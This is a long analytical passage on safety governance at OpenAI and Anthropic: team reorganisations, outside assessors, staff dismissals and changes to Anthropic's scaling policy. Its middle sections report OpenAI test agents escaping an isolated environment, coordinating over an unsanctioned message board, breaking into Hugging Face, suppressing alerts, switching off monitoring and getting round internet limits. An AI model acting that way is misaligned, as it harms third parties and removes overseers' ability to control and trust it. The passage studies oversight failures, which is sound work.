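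Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when safety is not in their mission. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal. The company's 2018 charter already had almost the same short sentence. The longer version, which included "safely", did little to help safety staff. It was in the filing for 2023, when executives were already refusing Superalignment's requests, if Kahn's sources are right. Ebrahim's point still holds, because a regulator or court can cite a written purpose even when employees ignore it.

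### Preparedness and its changing heads

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 to track the gravest dangers from its models. It listed four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt. The team would measure what models could do, attack them to find weaknesses, and write a policy for handling the risks. OpenAI published that policy in December as the Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Mądry, the team's head, told a US Senate forum that the team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

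One team covering all these areas can more easily spot risks that combine them. If a model scores just below the level of concern in both biology and hacking, a specialist in either field would pass it, but someone who sees both results might ask whether the model could help a person break into a laboratory's computers and use what is stored there.

Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the team for about nine months. In July 2024, days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety, OpenAI moved him without a public announcement to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations. By April 2025 Candela had stepped down and become an intern on a healthcare team.

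OpenAI told Obsolete at that point that several teams now shared the preparedness work. A staff Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance under Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The group's leadership would rotate every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The company also published a new version of the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the update overall, but he noticed that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests indicate what a determined and skilled user might get out of a model.

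### The reorganisation of July 2026

*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in Wired on 10 July 2026, reported that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as an analyst and took charge of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) says his work covered model alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, and training methods that reward a model for following written rules.

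Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice-president of research and head of alignment to the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen explained the change by saying that faster model training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In the same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and said that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. OpenAI had not yet discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, so the breach did not prompt the reorganisation.

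Achiam also told colleagues that week that he would leave, and Agarwal left the same month. They and Heidecke had worked at OpenAI for a combined total of about twenty years. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) doesn't quote any of them on their reasons. A source told Axios that people saw the wider run of executive departures before an expected IPO as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders.

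In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report for The Next Web and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

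The two accounts largely agree on who does the work, but differ on whether these people still form a team. Constantin argues that no single team now has an overall view. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one, though she also runs other safety work. Technology reporter Jackson Chen (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization* that the company had hired a new head of Preparedness earlier in the year, but the statement to The Next Web doesn't mention the post. OpenAI's denial is fair if that person still has staff and a budget, but otherwise the Preparedness team exists only in name.

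### Safety staff inside or outside model development

Mark Chen told Wired that safety work needs "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". Researchers choose a model's training data and reward signals well before launch. A safety researcher who works beside them can object to a reward for thumbs-up clicks while it is still easy to remove. A separate team that receives the finished model can do little except ask for a delay. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment staff into its research division in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping safety staff apart from other researchers might have been a problem all along, partly because it can set the two groups against each other.

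Defenders of separate safety teams worry about disputes between safety and research. A separate team has a leader whose only job is safety and who can take a dispute to the chief executive. It can also have its own budget and records, and the authority to say no. Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so she may have to settle such disputes herself before anyone above her has heard both sides. The Information gave critics of the 2024 change some credit for a similar reason: the change appeared to put more power directly under Altman.

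OpenAI's history fits neither argument well. Superalignment was a separate team with famous leaders, and OpenAI had publicly promised it resources, but executives still turned down its requests. Being separate gave the team little independence, because it never controlled its own computing power or had the right to stop a launch. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how a properly independent team would do.

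Integrating safety staff into research has worked no better so far. In April 2025, almost a year after the Superalignment researchers joined the research division, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI said such descriptions were not very fair. Later that month it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Its Model Behavior team, which worked close to the product, had noticed the problem before the release, but no rule required anyone to delay the release for them. Stan counts the July 2026 change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. If the earlier attempt had worked well, Chen should have had less trouble with coordination, although he could fairly argue that faster releases had made the job harder.

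A lab can also have safety researchers sit with the people who train a model while a smaller group, with its own head, decides whether the model may launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and, above it, the board's Safety and Security Committee could make that decision. Altman sat on the board committee when it began in May 2024 but had left it by September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI did not name the advisory group's members in the 2025 framework, so outsiders could not tell how many of them worked for the executives whose launches they reviewed. Splitting the work this way seems better than embedding all safety staff with the people who train models or keeping them all separate, provided that the people who decide on launches do not report to Glaese.

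If Chen is right, safety staff will catch faults earlier, and OpenAI's later models should launch with fewer problems like those in GPT-5.6. A fall in reported problems would be weak evidence of this, because testers might have become less willing to report them. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by publishing cases in which safety staff changed a training run or delayed a launch against the wishes of the research side.

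### What knowledge was at risk

Superalignment's publications are still available, but its members also knew which ideas had failed and which had only lacked computing power. A successor who cannot tell these apart may abandon a good idea. Some of the lost knowledge could date from before 2023, because Superalignment had absorbed most of the earlier alignment team.

When Brundage left, OpenAI lost someone who remembered how it had made its early policies. In 2019 the company had released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared misuse. A company post on safety in March 2025 presented that caution as part of a way of thinking OpenAI had since abandoned. Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused his former employer of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the staged release fitted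 the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends. Companies may reinterpret their past, and Brundage had his own record to defend. But if he had still worked there, he could have challenged the draft before OpenAI published it.

Preparedness probably had the most to lose from reorganisation, because its results are useful only if staff can compare one model with the next. To do that, they need to know why each threshold was set where it is and which tests have given false alarms. The framework records the rules but not necessarily the reasons for them, so a later manager may not learn why OpenAI dropped the test that Adler found missing from the 2025 version. OpenAI's commitments were unclear even to some staff. One former employee wrote to Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

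OpenAI could show that it had kept this knowledge in several ways:

- It could name a current owner for every safety promise it has made, including those of closed teams, and state whether it has kept each one.
- It could publish results from the same tests for successive models and explain why it dropped or changed any of them.
- It could record which Superalignment projects continued, which stopped, and why.
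- It could let an outside assessor question the staff who took over the work.

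## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face: reform under pressure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to leave the test. Several hundred of them joined the attack. In the same month, OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive.

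Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The reforms that followed were more expensive than anything OpenAI had done after the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and the company carried them out while local, state and federal officials were asking questions.

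### What the August reports found

OpenAI had at least two signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach. In its 26 August technical report, it described how agents had unexpectedly used one of its internal software tools to communicate with one another in May. In early July, agents compromised the same tool and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as an admission that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

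OpenAI needed better monitoring if nobody noticed the agents' messages in May. If somebody noticed and let the test continue, it needed to change who could stop a test and what they stood to lose by stopping it. An outage also tends to reach the engineers who keep services running, whose job is to restore the service, while odd behaviour by agents would interest alignment researchers. Each group could do its own work sensibly and still miss the connection between the two, as Kettl described in government agencies.

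Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' conduct and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit. In a summary, Greenblatt wrote that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff therefore had days to notice this.

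OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt also said that the field lacked good ways to oversee many agents working together. This partly excuses OpenAI, which could not have bought a proven system for overseeing them, but it is also a reason not to run so many agents at once with hacking tools.

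According to The Decoder, METR later argued that a full investigation might take weeks or months. Investigators would have to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies dealt with its causes. Six days were enough to learn a good deal about what the agents did, but outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI to learn what its managers knew in May.

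### Years of complaints about security

Staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters investigation, cites five people who knew of the complaints. Employees complained to senior executives and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

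Much of their concern was about how widely information circulated. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide channels on Slack, its internal messaging system, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone who thought the whole company could see too much.

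Another complaint was closer to what went wrong in July. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and OpenAI did not always check the changes. The staff were worried about outsiders breaking in, but an unchecked change to a test environment can also let agents escape, and OpenAI's agents did escape in July.

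People who speak to reporters after an accident may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Aschenbrenner's memo is better evidence because he wrote it three years earlier. OpenAI replied that it was among the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in security. It said it kept its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls and now reviewed its internal tools regularly.

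Openness also attracted researchers used to academic life, and a safety researcher who can read other teams' work may find faults in it. Tighter security slows work down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

### Pauses, engineers and a cancelled launch

OpenAI slowed some of its work after the breach. On 18 August it said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. That month, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters.

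If that figure is right, it matters more than a new policy would, because product teams lost people they wanted. It helped to have a product executive in charge, since Sottiaux could release the engineers himself. But he also has products to deliver, so he will feel pressure to take them back. In the autumn OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint", but a sprint is short, and somebody has to review changes to test environments for as long as researchers keep making them.

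The August measures did not prevent another failure. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* also reported that OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models while it strengthened its safeguards.

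On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 that bad behaviour could block a launch, and this is the clearest reported case of that happening. But releasing another model that overstepped its limits would have been unusually damaging in the middle of a scandal, so the decision is only moderate evidence of what executives would do in a year without one.

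Executives decide on each pause or cancellation individually. A safety case could make caution more routine. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it must state the assumptions it relies on. Without a safety case, the messages in May were an oddity that had done no visible harm. If a safety case for the July test had rested on the claim that agents could not communicate with one another, those messages would have refuted it, and somebody would have had to repair the environment or find another argument before the test went ahead.

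OpenAI had a safety-case programme, which Jasmine Wang helped to lead until the company dismissed her that autumn. Requiring a safety case before each dangerous test would shift the burden of proof from staff who suspect a danger to staff who want to run the test. This would work only if the reviewer had the power to reject a case. Otherwise staff would learn to write cases that pass, and OpenAI would have another reform that changed nothing in practice.

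Monitoring remained a weak point. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later OpenAI published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

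### Telling the people affected

Hugging Face discovered its own intrusion, but a victim with weaker defences may have to rely on the company whose agents broke in to learn of a breach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's attorney general alleges OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the public heard about an Australian intrusion among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure. If the June date is right, at least three weeks passed between the intrusion and the admission.

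OpenAI could not report an intrusion before detecting it, so a delay of this kind may come from poor monitoring rather than reluctance to disclose it. However, someone must also decide when a suspicion is strong enough to warn the victim. Companies have reasons to finish their own inquiry first, since an early warning may prove wrong and will probably become public, but the victim needs to know at once which data to protect. A fixed deadline for warning victims would take the decision away from the people whom a warning would embarrass. By October, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri was saying that the company had notified the affected organisations.

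### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

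The three replied on 8 October in a letter to the company's main safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also gave an account of each dismissal:

- Korbak's work required close contact with outside investigators, and OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation went on. He said separately that the company had told him, in speech only, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR.
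- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable. He said he had checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported him.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

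OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note, which Financial Express reproduced. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

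Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI may know of serious breaches that the three left out, and employers often have good reasons to keep them private. The three also had good reason to present their own conduct favourably. OpenAI may also have had a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information but an unclear exception for working with evaluators, in which case both sides could describe the same policy honestly and still disagree about whether it was clear.

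Their colleagues face the simpler problem of deciding what to do next week. Suppose a researcher with unvested shares worth $1 million wants to ask an outside evaluator about a worrying result. She thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the email will turn out to break a rule and lose her the shares. Her expected loss is $30,000, before counting her salary and reputation, while almost all the benefit of the email goes to other people, so she will probably not send it. OpenAI's motive for the earlier dismissals matters to this calculation only if it changes her 3 per cent estimate.

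A strict but clear rule would do less harm than a vague one. If it forbade an employee to send test results outside the company but allowed her to discuss methods, she could discuss methods without fear. When a rule is vague, staff usually ask a manager. Balesni says he did that and lost his job anyway. If his colleagues believe him, they can no longer rely on a manager's permission to protect them, and managers may hesitate to give it.

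Korbak et al. wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but did not say how many. OpenAI says that spirited and highly critical debates take place every day. Staff had spoken out before, when 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If a similar petition drew fewer signatures now, the reason could be fear or a belief that the company had improved.

The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The research leaders replied that many researchers already did so productively, and repeated the company's commitment to outside assessors, but they did not state the rules. OpenAI could publish those rules without discussing anyone's conduct, which would meet its concern for privacy and help its remaining employees.

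### Robinson's argument against trial and error

David Robinson objected to OpenAI's whole way of working. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He resigned and, on 3 October, published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic.

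OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems in use and improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

Robinson's word "guarantees" is right if models become more dangerous at least as fast as the safeguards improve. If every launch carries a 5 per cent risk of serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in 20 launches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and it approaches certainty as launches continue. Supporters of iterative deployment expect the risk to fall as the company learns. If it halved after each launch, starting from 5 per cent, the chance of ever having a serious failure would stay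 below 10 per cent.

The events of 2026 favour him on that point. OpenAI tightened security after July but had another escape in September. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an Israeli report on the essay, includes his account that the monitoring system alerted staff to the September escape but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have. OpenAI's own finding that more capable models are harder to supervise also supports him.

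How severe the failures are matters even more than how often they happen. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Hugging Face contained the July intrusion. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn from mistakes like these, though other people bear some of the harm. Robinson worries that a severe enough failure would leave no chance to try again. He cites a warning by Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, that a rapid rise in AI capabilities could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Anyone who thinks this is likely should reject trial and error for the most capable models, even if it works well for correcting a chatbot's tone.

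OpenAI has argued that wide release makes society safer. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes their case for a "resilience ecosystem". Hugging Face's response supports their case, since its own defences worked. But a car crash harms a limited number of people, so society could learn from many crashes, which may not be true of AI accidents.

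The comparison also leaves out that the agents escaped in July during an internal test, and that one of the two models involved had not been released to the public. A slower release schedule would not have prevented the escape. Robinson's complaint fits the facts better if it covers training and testing as well as release, as his remedies do. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wants AI companies to use the safety expertise of other industries and to develop new science before they build much more capable systems. He gives nuclear plants and busy airports as models because they have enough layers of protection that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. An automatic shutdown behind the human monitors would be such a layer. But engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how AI models fail, so borrowing the methods without the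 new science would achieve only part of what he wants.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI did both in 2026, but the pauses followed failures, which fits Robinson's description of how the company works. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against his view, because internal tests found the fault before customers had the model.

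On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the breach the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also called it one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had itself reported these as cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, and not all of them are confirmed attacks. Pusateri said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

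Bonta asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. He also wants a judge to make the company surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, and these remedies could matter a great deal. However, a judge who orders OpenAI to review its test environments still cannot make its managers welcome reports of problems. The suit may even make managers less willing to record problems, since OpenAI's own count of incidents has become evidence against the company.

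### Outside assessors: the promise and the programme

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced the first phase on 16 November, the day California sued. It linked the programme to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that it had signed in September. The newsletter thezvi sets out the terms for each of the four assessors:

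| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; contact with staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
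| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some of what it learns |

These are serious studies by capable organisations. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, and Transluce can judge whether the company's tests would find what they are meant to find. Few companies let outsiders see unreleased models and training data. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

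The assessors will still see much less than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of them can read OpenAI's Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. If someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, but an employee with a complaint about her manager is unlikely to wait for such a request.

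METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The follow-on study planned with Transluce supports that expectation a little, since it should cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

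There is a reasonable case for some limits. AI companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Few security officers would want to give more people access to the company's messages after that. OpenAI's two reforms conflict here, because outside scrutiny requires showing sensitive information to more people while better security requires restricting it. OpenAI has also restricted its own staff's access to sensitive work, so "employee-like" access may come to cover less than it did in September.

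OpenAI's outside evaluators have gained more freedom to publish since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under Apollo's better terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

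Apollo faces a stricter condition on what employees tell it. It may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that colleagues had seen the agents' messages in May and that a manager had told them to carry on, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, most likely from the Slack messages it cannot read. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Nobody would be likely to ask the engineer anyway, because none of the four assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI's staff follow the company's safety rules.

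## Anthropic's safety policy: changing a written promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its main safety promise in writing in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew that commitment. Anthropic keeps the old versions of the policy on its website, so outsiders can see which words changed and when. They have no comparable record for OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team.

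### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the policy loosely on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require stricter containment for deadlier organisms. The policy sorted AI models into AI safety levels (ASLs). Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning that it might give information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be of practical use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

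Each level came with safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat. It would release the model only if leading experts had tried to get its help in causing a catastrophe and failed. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it learned to build such models faster than it learned to protect them.

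Anthropic set its tests to trigger well before the real danger, so that a pause would start early enough to be useful. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It would test a model after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold margin between the point where a test triggered and the point where the danger began. For example, if a test triggers at 100 units and the danger begins at 600, a model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but its next test would come at 396, still below 600. If a test triggered, staff would stop training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had not been, training would resume only once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

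Anthropic's board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The company had to publish any change before it took effect, but it did not need anyone else's consent. The first version said the company might substantially loosen its restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

### Five versions in two and a half years

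| Version | Main changes | When Anthropic had to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels with listed safeguards; tests at least every three months | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Capability thresholds that trigger "required safeguards"; tests every six months; no fixed sixfold margin | Until the required safeguards, or interim measures as good, were in place |
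| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more duty to define the next level's tests in advance | As in 2.0 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans separated from recommendations to the industry; public safety goals and regular risk reports | Only if it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards |

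The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) worked as conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Uncertainty therefore led to caution, as it would under a properly enforced safety case.

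Under this rule, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 even though it could not settle whether its newest models had crossed the biological threshold. To meet the standard, it had built automatic filters that block dangerous questions and answers. This is good evidence that the policy changed what its engineers did, though only in a case where the burden of complying was manageable.

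Other evidence is less favourable. With version 2.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses under the first policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Reporting so short a delay suggests that the company was checking its own conduct. But it responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the old deadline led to hurried tests. It had also not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, and version 2.0 dropped the margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that a few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risks the standard addressed. Each reason is plausible, but all three changes made compliance easier and came when the old wording was proving inconvenient.

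### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong claim that the model was safe, but the results did not prove it was dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models had appeared by then. Second, governments had moved more slowly on safety than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

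In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic set out what the whole industry should do, but added, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It chose to admit this rather than define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, which it said would betray the policy's purpose. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

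A footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Otherwise, it had to stop. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor close behind can contain the danger. Anthropic judges that evidence itself, and companies rarely know that much about their rivals. If every lab adopted the same terms, each could wait for proof that the others were being cautious, and none would slow down first.

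Outside reaction was mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre for AI governance, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This concern is serious because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, a result Anthropic counted among the policy's successes.

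Whether a lone pause does any good depends on the danger. A pause by Anthropic would achieve little against a terrorist who could get the same help from a rival's chatbot. But it would stop Anthropic's own agents from breaking into other people's computers, whatever its rivals did. The company's argument against pausing alone is much stronger in the first case, though version 3.0 applies it to both.

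The new version did add duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest known model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Under the earlier versions, outsiders might not have learned of such a model until its release. The company also sets public goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly so that departments with other priorities will work together on them. It describes these goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments, and grades its own progress.

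### What can hold a company to its own policy

Anthropic can rewrite its promise, but until it does, the promise still constrains the company somewhat. An executive who wants to ignore it must either break it in front of colleagues or persuade the board to change it publicly. Both take time and invite questions. How much this matters depends on who can impose consequences on the company for a bad change.

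Reputation is the most obvious restraint. Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, and its old policy versions are public, so a retreat is easy to spot. But the record is weakest for version 3.0, the largest retreat. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for the small revisions of May 2025 and spring 2026 but not for this one, which its changelog covers in two sentences and a link. Customers may not care much either, since few of them choose a coding assistant for its maker's views on pausing AI development.

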